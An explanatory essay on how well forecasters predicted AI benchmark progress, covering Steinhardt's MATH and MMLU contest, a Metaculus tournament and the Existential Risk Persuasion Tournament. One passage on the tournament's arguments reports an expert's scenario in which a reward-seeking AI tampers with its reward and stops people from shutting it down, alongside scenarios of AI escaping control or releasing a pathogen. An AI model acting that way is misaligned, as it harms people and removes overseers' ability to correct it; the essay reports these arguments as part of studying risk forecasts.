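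The best language model solved 6.9 percent of the MATH problems, and larger models did little better than small ones. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from the relationship between size and accuracy and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reach 40 percent. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, had 175 billion, or about 10¹¹. They concluded that large gains would require new algorithms. Models were less accurate when they wrote out a solution before answering, although this helps people.

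MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. With four options per question, guessing scores 25 percent. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reported that people recruited online scored 34.5 percent, and it estimated that experts in each subject would score about 90. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, and the best model tested scored 48.9.

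### The first results

Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform where people win money for accurate forecasts. About 60 to 70 people forecast each benchmark, giving both a single best guess and a probability distribution over possible scores. The other two benchmarks were Something Something v2, which measures how well a system recognises actions in video, and CIFAR-10, which the contest used to measure how well a system classifies small pictures that someone has altered to fool it.

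| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent intervals. If the four questions were independent and the forecasters well calibrated, two or more misses would happen only about 5 percent of the time. But better language models raised the scores on both benchmarks, so the two misses were closer to one large surprise than two. Progress on MATH and MMLU was faster than forecast, while systems got better at resisting altered images more slowly than forecast.

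The size of the MATH miss also depended on chance. The 50.3 percent came from Google's Minerva model, and Google released the result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7 percent, so with a deadline one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been about six points too high instead of 38 points too low. But the forecasts for later years were also far too low. The same forecasters had expected 21 percent in June 2023, 31 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025, and Minerva nearly reached the 2025 figure three years early.

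Steinhardt thought these forecasts were too optimistic when he first saw them in 2021. He was surprised that anyone expected more than 50 percent on MATH by 2025, and he wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have been that high. He guessed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have predicted even less progress. He may be right, but nobody recorded such researchers' forecasts in advance, so the contest doesn't show whether domain experts would have done worse than generalists.

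### Small prizes and an awkward interface

Perhaps the forecasters didn't try very hard because the prizes were small. The contest offered $30,000 over four years, but only $3,000 of that was for 2022. If Hypermind split the 2022 money evenly over the six topics, two of which were about computing power, each participant could expect about $8 for a MATH forecast, and few people would spend an afternoon reading about mathematical reasoning for that amount.

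Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions, so their intervals were narrower than they wanted. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record on other platforms, complained about this when he entered. Afterwards he thought there was a 40 percent chance that the MMLU result would have fallen within his 90 percent interval if he could have widened it. For MATH, he was 90 percent sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The limit on width also does little to explain why the best guess for MATH was so low.

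A separate forecast is better evidence that neither problem explains the miss. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026, using a tool that allowed any distribution. The 50.3 percent that Minerva reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so they gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the record would be higher than that by then. Since a record can't go down, they must have thought such a score even less likely by 2022.

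Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, describes Samotsvety, the forecasting group he belongs to, as relatively bullish about AI transforming technology. He suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a long period of technological stagnation. The Good Judgment Project advises forecasters not to predict too much change, which often helps on geopolitical questions. People who build a good record on those questions may carry the habit over to AI.

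### Which outside view failed

In 2021, past data could support very different forecasts. One approach was to extrapolate from scores on MATH itself, which were low and barely rose with model size. That trend implied little progress, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues expected unless someone found new algorithms. The extrapolation relied on a single flat series, which was short because the benchmark was only months old.

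The other approach was to use a base rate, the speed at which scores had risen on earlier language benchmarks after their release. This suggested much faster progress. The introduction to the MMLU paper, published a year before the contest, described the history. GLUE, a collection of language tests, came out in 2018, and the top models beat the human score within a year. Researchers then built a harder version, SuperGLUE, and about a year later models had essentially matched people on it too. Scores on several tests of common sense were also rising quickly toward human level.

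In *Personal forecasting retrospective: 2020-2022*, Lifland (2022) lists neglecting this base rate among his mistakes. In 2021 he predicted even slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU, commenting that MATH looked extremely challenging and that the best score was 6.9 percent. He credits the point about base rates to the AI researcher Owain Evans, who raised it in a discussion of the results. Evans gave the example of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3 percent in the original paper to 49 percent within a year.

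LAMBADA would have given a very good forecast. Its best score closed about 45 percent of the gap to 100 in that year, and closing the same share of the gap on MATH would have raised the record from 6.9 to about 49 percent. But Evans already knew the MATH result when he picked this example, and he acknowledged the hindsight. LAMBADA is also only one case, and a forecaster in 2021 could have found others where scores rose more slowly. GLUE and SuperGLUE are imperfect comparisons too, because models started much closer to human scores on them than on MATH. Still, the earlier benchmarks support a much wider forecast. Evans thought that even a score of 80 percent on MATH by June 2022 should have had more than a 5 percent chance.

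An inside view that looked carefully at the details could also have raised the forecast. The 6.9 percent score came from a version of GPT-2 with only 1.5 billion parameters, which the researchers had first trained on a large set of mathematics exercises. They couldn't give GPT-3 the same training because OpenAI's interface didn't allow it. A model of 0.1 billion parameters trained on these exercises did about as well as one 130 times larger that wasn't. The record was therefore weak evidence of what a well-funded laboratory could do by training a very large model on plenty of mathematics, which is part of what Google did with Minerva. Lifland similarly criticized himself for underestimating how many easy improvements were available and how many people would look for them after GPT-3.

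Other details in the paper were misleading. Having models write out their steps lowered accuracy in 2021, but a year later it was one of the main reasons Minerva did so well. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that progress would need new methods, but people who concluded that progress would be slow didn't expect those methods to arrive so soon.

Few of the other Hypermind forecasters explained their numbers, and competing for a fixed pot of money gave them a reason not to, so it is unclear whether Lifland's reasoning was typical. He finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 contest, slightly above average despite his two bad misses, so plenty of others must have done no better.

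### Steinhardt's forecast for 2023

After the first results, Steinhardt decided to make his own forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores on 30 June 2023. He and his research group spent one hour on this in July 2022. They listed considerations, looked things up, wrote down initial forecasts, discussed them and revised them. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the reasoning in full.

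For MATH, they began with the trend. The record score had risen from 6.9 percent in March 2021 to 50.3 percent in June 2022, which Steinhardt put at 2.9 points a month. Another year at that rate would bring it to 85 percent. (The dates are nearly 16 months apart, so the rate was closer to 2.7 points a month, which would bring the score to about 83 percent.) The trend was a poor one to extrapolate because it was a line through two points and nearly all of the rise had come in one day.

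Steinhardt then adjusted this forecast with a base rate. Scores on earlier benchmarks had often jumped soon after release and then risen more slowly, sometimes far more slowly. He guessed that progress on MATH would be 60 percent as fast as before, which gave a forecast of 71 percent.

The inside view started from how Minerva worked. Google had taken PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva wrote out its reasoning step by step. It also attempted each problem many times and gave the most common answer, which added almost 17 points because wrong attempts usually differ from one another more than right ones do. The group estimated how much further each of these techniques could go. For example, a smaller version of Minerva produced at least one correct solution among 256 attempts on 68 percent of the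 problems, but taking the most common answer got only about 43 percent right. A better way to choose among the attempts could therefore add up to 25 points.

Steinhardt added up the likely gains and found a 14-point improvement easy to imagine, 21 points fairly plausible, and 28 not out of the question. His median was 21 points, which again gave a forecast of 71 percent. He also noted that Minerva lost about 15 points to simple calculation errors, which looked easy to fix.

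All of this assumed that someone would try, so Steinhardt went back to base rates to estimate the chance that nobody would. He counted six language models since the start of 2019 that had set new records across a broad range of tests, about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in a year is 18 percent. He guessed that major papers on mathematics appeared at a rate of about 1.1 a year, which gives a 33 percent chance of none. If the two were independent, the chance of neither would be 6 percent. He settled on a 12 percent chance of no significant progress, because a slow year for one would probably be a slow year for the other and a new model might not use all of Minerva's tricks.

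Steinhardt combined these numbers by intuition and got a median of 71 percent. The median on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, was 74, so he raised his to 73. He gave a 10 percent chance to a score below 55 and the same chance to one above 90.

The two estimates of 71 percent, one from the trend and one from the list of improvements, weren't independent. Steinhardt chose the 60 percent slowdown partly because he saw so many easy improvements left. A more pessimistic reading of the same history, with progress 30 percent as fast as before, would have given about 61 percent. He took his starting point from the outside view, along with the expectation that progress usually slows, and used the details of the case to decide how much to slow it.

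### Right answer, partly right reasons

The record on 30 June 2023 was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. OpenAI researchers set it with a version of GPT-4 they had trained on mathematics. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) estimated how much each improvement on his earlier list had contributed.

| Source of improvement | Gain expected in 2022 | Gain estimated in 2023 |
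|---|---|---|
| Better choice among many answers | 8 points, perhaps 25 | none that counted |
| More training on mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | 8 |
| Better-trained base model | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | not listed | 2 |

The gains in the last column are Steinhardt's guesses, since OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4. They add up to 18 points, the total he gives, but the record rose by 19.3.

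Steinhardt was right that a larger and better-trained model would help and that step-by-step reasoning had room to improve. He had mainly expected people to find better ways of prompting a finished model to reason, but as far as he could tell, most of the gain from reasoning came from training the model on correct solutions it had written itself. His most promising idea, a better way to choose among many answers, added about 10 points in the same OpenAI paper, but that result didn't count because the researchers had used training data that the contest rules excluded. He had also expected more training on mathematics, but the new model got much less of it than Minerva had. He forgot that larger models are usually trained on more data as well.

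Several of the individual estimates were thus wrong, but their errors largely cancelled out. Forecasts that add up many small causes often benefit from this, so an accurate total is weak evidence that the individual estimates were right. Steinhardt judged the reasoning "good but not great". He thought that next time he should leave more room for improvements he hadn't thought of and for new models that were worse in some respects.

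Steinhardt's MMLU forecast relied more on the trend, because more teams had worked on the benchmark and progress had been steadier. Scores had risen by about 1.2 points a month, and he assumed three-quarters of that rate, or 10.8 points over the year. He also noticed that Minerva was much better than the record holder, DeepMind's Chinchilla, on science and mathematics questions. A model with the strengths of both would score about 74.2 percent, against Chinchilla's 67.5. Adding the 10.8 points to 74.2 gave 85, while adding only the other specific improvements he could foresee gave 79. His final median was 82.

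GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. He had correctly expected most of the gain to come from general improvements in language models, though he somewhat underestimated how much larger models would help. He also had some luck. He added a full year's trend to the score he estimated for a combination of Minerva and Chinchilla. Combining them would have been part of that year's progress, so he arguably counted the same gain twice. Starting from the actual record would have given 78 percent, which is further from the result.

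### Metaculus and Hypermind

Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt, who ranked it slightly ahead of himself overall. On MATH, its median forecast was 74 percent and his was 73, while the actual result was 69.6. On MMLU, its forecast was slightly higher than his and more accurate. The two forecasts weren't fully independent, because Steinhardt had raised his MATH forecast from 71 to bring it closer to Metaculus's, which made it slightly less accurate.

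Hypermind's forecasters also had a second chance, and did worse. In July 2022 their median forecast for June 2023 was 64.1 percent on MATH, which was reasonable. Their median on MMLU was 72.5 percent, nearly 14 points below the result, which again fell far outside their distribution. Steinhardt said at the time that 72.5 seemed too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would beat it. Hypermind's forecasts stayed open until mid-August, a month after he published that argument.

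There are several possible reasons why one crowd did better than the other, and the contest can't separate them. Metaculus opened its question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), on 4 July 2022, four days after Minerva came out, so everybody there knew about it. The question's background text also told them that the 2022 result had been far outside the earlier forecasts. On Hypermind some of the forecasts for 2023 may have dated from 2021. One reader of Steinhardt's results asked whether stale forecasts like these explained the poor accuracy. Another, who had taken part, thought that Hypermind's traders knew less about AI and that its display of the current score drew uninformed people toward low numbers. (Superforecasters and domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also forecast both benchmarks, but for 2024 and 2030.)

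Two results are far too few to rank forecasters with confidence, and the release of GPT-4 decided both. If OpenAI had held it back for four more months, as it easily might have, both records would probably have been lower, and Hypermind's caution might have looked wise. Steinhardt noted that he had only two data points, though he thought it counted in his favour that much of the reasoning had also held up. He was also responsible for settling any ambiguity about the results, which he admitted was not ideal.

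### A wider check: the Metaculus AI Progress tournament

A larger set of questions gives some idea of whether MATH and MMLU were typical. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus. Its three rounds ran from December 2020 to April 2021 and offered $43,500 for accurate forecasts, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress discussion*. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. These covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of research papers in various fields, and economic measures such as technology companies' share prices.

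Prieto checked for bias by looking at where each result fell within the forecast distribution. If forecasters have no bias, results should be spread evenly across its percentiles. Over all 69 questions they roughly were, but only because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Progress on benchmarks was usually faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of papers grew more slowly. Results on the economic questions also tended to be lower than forecast, though not by enough to rule out chance.

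The Metaculus forecasts were only a little better than spreading probability evenly over the whole allowed range. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which that even spread gets 0 and higher is better. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions on the site that asked for a number, and about 30 percent of them scored below 0. Accuracy was no worse on questions with a horizon of about two years than on those that resolved within one year, and it didn't improve with the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100.

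Metaculus's record on AI looks better when the sample includes its other AI questions. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* (2023) reports a Brier score of 0.182 for the site's weighted forecast on yes-or-no questions about AI, and 0.207 for the plain community forecast. Brier scores run from 0 to 1, lower is better, and always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. Prieto notes that the AI scores are still worse than the site's average across all subjects.

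Prieto's notes on the biggest misses suggest that forecasters made smaller versions of the MATH mistake on other questions. In early 2021, for instance, they expected almost no change by June in the best score on COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures. About a month after the question closed, a new paper raised the record from roughly 57 to 58.7, an ordinary step by the standards of the previous few years. On another question about images, the first forecasts were close to the eventual result, but forecasters lowered them as months passed without news. Benchmark records tend to stay flat and then jump when somebody publishes, so a few months without a new record are little help in predicting the next month.

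The top score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, was 90.9 percent in both June 2021 and February 2023, although forecasters had expected it to rise by about a point. New benchmarks with low scores had a history of rapid gains, so a reference class that combined them with old benchmarks near their ceiling would have given a base rate that suited neither group.

On the other topics, forecasters often made the opposite mistake and assumed that growth would continue. They expected about 9,600 new papers on language processing in the year to January 2022, but researchers posted about 8,100. They also expected the best graphics cards in January 2022 to offer nearly three times the performance per dollar that they actually did, because nobody had allowed for a shortage that sharply raised prices.

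## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its first accuracy results

In 2022 Philip Tetlock, who had helped lead the Good Judgment Project, ran a forecasting tournament with the economist Ezra Karger and other colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. They put superforecasters and domain experts on the same teams and had them argue about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accurate short-run forecasters hold a particular view of long-run risk. The experts were supposed to contribute knowledge and the superforecasters skill with probabilities, so that the two groups would converge on good predictions. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that the groups did not converge.

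The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Some of the institute's pages swap these two numbers, apparently by mistake, since they also count 88 superforecasters among those who answered the questions on AI risk.) About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Many of the questions were about 2050 or 2100, but 38 questions had answers by mid-2025, and the institute has scored the forecasts on those.

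### Four stages and three kinds of reward

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Karger about the tournament's design. In the first stage, participants forecast alone. In the second, they joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. In the last stage, every team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage, and they wrote more than five million words explaining them.

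Every participant answered the main questions about extinction and catastrophe and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023).

The organisers paid participants for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. To reward persuasion, they also gave cash to the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. Nobody can score the questions about later years for decades, so for those the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast and earned more the closer they came.

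Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard about a question that has no answer yet, but it measures how well they know other people's opinions. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, but Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, points out that their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they may just know what their colleagues think. This matters because people with high reciprocal scores also gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score, a group of only five people, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24 percent, while AI experts as a whole put it at 3 percent.

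The tournament had no control group, unlike the Good Judgment Project's experiments on teamwork. Everyone went through the same four stages, so any change in their forecasts could have come from the discussion, the news that summer or having more time to think.

### How the two sides argued about AI

The final median forecasts on AI were far apart:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
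|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 0.38% | 3% |

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and Hadshar quotes the summaries at length. People on both sides used the outside view as well as the inside view.

The sceptics used two base rates. The first was the record of predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. One team recalled bold claims that had not come true, such as those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and another wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had always been far too optimistic. The second base rate was how often disasters on this scale happen. Some members of one team thought killing nearly everyone was very improbable on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate".

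The worried participants cited a more recent track record. A member of one team listed four AI systems from 2022, including Minerva, and thought that most machine-learning researchers ten years earlier would have considered such abilities very unlikely by 2022. The same team cited the first results of Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind.

Predictions of AGI had been too early for decades, while forecasts of particular test scores had recently been too low. A forecaster who relied on the first record would discount the experts, and one who relied on the second would expect even more progress than the experts did. In remarks that a reader quoted under Hadshar's post, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that he could see why someone who followed AI through the headlines would notice 75 years of hype and expect more of it. He added that claims about a field's progress rarely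 switch quickly from overstatement to understatement, but he believed that claims about AI had done so.

The arguments about mechanisms were more detailed. One team's AI expert argued that for a system that pursues a reward, tampering with the reward would usually take less effort than earning it as intended. People who noticed the tampering would want to shut the system down or change it. The system would foresee this, and could protect its reward only by stopping them. Other participants described an AI that improves its own design until nobody can control it, or one that gains control of supply chains or releases an engineered pathogen.

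Sceptics replied mostly that killing almost everyone would be logistically difficult. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes with no outside contact. To leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, an AI would have to hunt down such people, though they would be no threat to it. One team argued that an AI would have no more reason to exterminate them than to exterminate raccoons. Others expected the world's armed forces to fight back, or doubted that anyone would give an AI control of nuclear weapons. The existence of remote populations is a good reason to think extinction much less likely than a catastrophe that kills 10 percent of humanity, but it does little to lower the chance of such a catastrophe, on which the groups also disagreed.

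Karger thinks the groups agreed where history offers a base rate. His example is extinction from natural causes such as an asteroid, for which there are millions of years of evidence. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance by 2100 at about 0.004 percent. The forecasts on pandemics fit this less well. Clancy reports that superforecasters gave a 3.6 percent chance, and experts 8.1 percent, that a non-engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Pandemics also have a long historical record, yet the gap was proportionally almost as wide as the one for engineered pathogens (4 percent for superforecasters and 10.25 percent for experts). Only 14 biosecurity experts took part, so these figures are rough, but a shared historical record doesn't guarantee agreement.

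A survey after the tournament tested one possible source of the disagreement by asking people to assume that AGI, which it defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. (The starting figures differ from the table because not everyone answered the survey.) Both groups' estimates therefore depended heavily on when AGI arrives. But even when both groups assumed it would arrive by 2070, the experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters', so most of the disagreement was about what would happen afterwards.

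### Months of argument, little convergence

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash". The clearest movement was on extinction from AI by 2100:

| | First forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |

The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 because both groups lowered their estimates, the experts by more. The ratio changed much less, with the experts' estimate going from 12 times the other group's to 8 times. The change was statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent, and they may not have been, since teammates read the same arguments. Karger also thought that news about work on AI safety might have reassured the experts.

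The tournament can't show whether discussion made forecasts on the short-run questions better or worse. People answered more questions as the tournament went on, so there were too few first forecasts to compare with the final ones. Karger called this a flaw. The accuracy results below describe forecasts made after months of discussion.

The quality of the debate varied. Karger remembers an expert who took a number from *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Their discussion got no further. In other discussions, people changed their forecasts after a teammate pointed out a fact they had missed. Several participants complained in comments under Hadshar's post. One said only about a third of the team joined in the discussion. Another saw people give an event a higher chance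 of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A third thought the best discussions came in the later stages.

McCluskey criticized the tournament's structure. He thought the discussion was mostly exhausted after a couple of weeks, but it went on for nearly three months and was spread over 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He wrote that many superforecasters suspected the recent progress was more hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. More time and better focus might not have been enough, though, since the 22 people the institute brought together in 2023 to debate only AI risk hardly converged either.

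Argument changed few minds, but members of the public greatly lowered their estimates after seeing a short list of probabilities. The institute asked several hundred people on the survey site Prolific about the same risks. Their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 percent, between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. The institute then showed them eight or ten examples of rare events with their true probabilities and asked again. The new median was one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

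The examples Karger calls "reference classes" only show people what a small probability looks like. They are not reference classes in the usual sense, because deaths from lightning are not similar to extinction from AI. Seeing such examples can still help, as Karger demonstrated on Rodriguez during the interview. Rodriguez first guessed that a person's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The actual figure is around one in 50,000. But when the researchers gave the public a list without the rarest events, several people chose the lowest number on it, as they apparently had before. They may have meant "very unlikely" and picked whichever number seemed to express that.

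As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tried this on superforecasters or experts. Their estimates might be steadier, since these groups spent far longer on them. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with a difference between 0.4 percent and 3 percent on a question nobody can check.

### The first 38 answers

In 2025 the institute scored the questions that had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the findings. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

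| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The tournament forecasters' errors on MATH are harder to excuse than those of Steinhardt's first contestants, who made their predictions before Minerva's result came out. Tournament participants could revise their forecasts until the end of October 2022, four months after that result, and at least one team discussed both Minerva and the Hypermind results.

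The same groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Well-educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the 3rd percentile.

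The climate results help explain how experts could be clearly more accurate than superforecasters on AI but about equally accurate overall. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The four AI outcomes were also only about a tenth of the questions, so a large advantage on them would have a small effect on overall accuracy.

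### Two simple rules

The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two rules that need no judgment. One assumes that the latest value will stay the same and that an event that hasn't happened yet won't happen. The other extrapolates the past trend. Neither the typical superforecaster nor the typical expert beat either rule.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, roughly the difference between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat trend extrapolation. Combining forecasts cancels out much of the noise in individual ones, but not an error that everyone shares, such as underestimating AI progress.

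The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule is hard to beat on a rare event unless the event occurs. Suppose that it gives a nuclear attack a probability of zero, and a careful forecaster gives it 3 percent. If there is no attack, the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0018 (on the scale from 0 to 2). If there is one, the rule gets the worst possible score, 2, and the forecaster gets 1.88. The rule therefore scores slightly better nearly every time, even though a probability of zero is a bad basis for planning. The rule would also have done well on carbon capture, because the industry captured only 0.01 million tonnes in 2024 and must have captured little in 2022.

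The institute's summary doesn't report the two rules' results on the AI questions separately, but the no-change rule must have missed all four outcomes in the table, because it can never predict a new record or a first gold medal.

Trend extrapolation is harder to judge. For MATH, a trend line fitted to scores from before Minerva would have stayed nearly flat at about 7 percent. A line that includes Minerva's score rises by about 2.7 points a month and reaches 100 percent around the start of 2024. For MMLU, Steinhardt's trend of 1.2 points a month would have risen from 67.5 percent in mid-2022 to 100 percent in the autumn of 2024. No score can keep rising in a straight line to 100 percent, so these two rising trends would have given forecasts that were somewhat too high, but they would have prepared a forecaster for very large gains. For the Olympiad, there were hardly any earlier results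 to extrapolate from.

Participants may generally have put too little trust in AI trends. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their views on the cost of the largest AI training runs with those of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such trends. Epoch's range for annual spending growth was 34 to 91 percent, compared with 6 to 11 percent for the superforecasters and 6 to 20 percent for the experts. The experts, a group that included specialists in other fields, were much closer to the superforecasters than to Epoch.

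The forecasts would have been more accurate if people had stayed closer to the status quo on carbon capture and moved further from it on AI, where following the recent trend would have taken them in the right direction. Someone who knew only that simple rules often beat forecasters would not have known which rule to use for each subject.

### Whether the experts' knowledge helped

The experts assigned each of the four AI outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Their knowledge of the field may explain the difference. People who worked on language models in 2022 had seen how reliably models improved as they got larger, and could tell which weaknesses looked easy to fix. A superforecaster with a long record of forecasting elections and gold prices lacked that experience.

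A question about training costs gave a similar result. Superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and AI experts expected $65 million. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that both figures would prove too low, the superforecasters' more so. He also said, before the full scoring, that experts might be more accurate on AI because the field was moving quickly. The institute therefore had a reason to look at AI separately, and didn't just search 38 results for a subject where the groups differed. But Karger had already seen how a couple of the questions were going.

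The climate results are the main reason to doubt that subject knowledge made the AI experts more accurate. If it did, experts on climate technology should also have done better, but they did worse on the two published examples. Perhaps people who choose to work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and in a fast-growing field optimists can forecast better than pessimists without any inside knowledge. The AI experts may have had both knowledge and optimism, and these results can't separate the two effects.

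Steinhardt's contest doesn't settle the matter either. The Metaculus crowd, mostly volunteers, did about as well in it as Steinhardt, a specialist, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the contest as evidence that some types of forecaster predict AI better than others.

The number of independent tests is also smaller than it looks. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are all tests of language models, and a better model usually raises all three scores. The Olympiad result depended on some of the same advances in reasoning. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how closely the four outcomes are connected. If they were fully independent, one would multiply the ratios of the two groups' probabilities:

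2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', and an observer who began with no preference should end up more than 98 percent confident that the experts' forecasts were better. If all four reflected one event, the surprising progress of language models, the ratio would be about 2.8 and the observer should be only about 74 percent confident. The right level of confidence is between the two, probably closer to 74 percent.

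The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters, but still inaccurate. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6 percent had a Brier score of 1.67, and the superforecasters' 2.3 percent had a score of 1.91. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of even odds would have scored 0.50. An organiser who had recruited only AI experts in 2022 would have got better forecasts of AI, but would still have been unprepared for what happened.

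### Accuracy now and risk in 2100

Short-run accuracy has so far not shown whose views on long-run risk to trust, although the tournament's designers had hoped it would. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the main risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

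Karger had expected something like this. When he compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, their median forecasts on short-run questions were much the same. If two people agree about the next three years but disagree about the next 75, events in the next three years can't show which of them is right. The accuracy score also covers topics as varied as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and skill at forecasting hydrogen prices may have little to do with judging whether people will keep control of advanced AI.

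The experts' better accuracy on the AI questions is only a limited reason to trust their 3 percent estimate of extinction risk over the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. The rationales show that the disagreement about extinction was only partly about how fast AI would improve, and both groups expected advanced AI within a few decades. They disagreed more about whether governments would regulate it, whether developers could make it safe and whether anything could kill people in such numbers. Results on the MATH benchmark don't test those beliefs. The near-zero correlation doesn't show that the superforecasters were right either, since it would be the same if the experts were right.

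More questions will resolve in 2030, including ones about the share of US GDP from software and information services, US spending on computer research and development, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave Bostrom's affirmation a 1 percent chance, and the experts gave it 9 percent.

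## Conditional trees: finding the questions whose answers would change a forecast

The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts to comment on a draft list of questions, but they had no measure of how much each answer should matter to a forecast for 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic approach by asking people what events would change their minds about AI risk, turning the answers into forecasting questions and calculating how informative each question was.

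### Double crux

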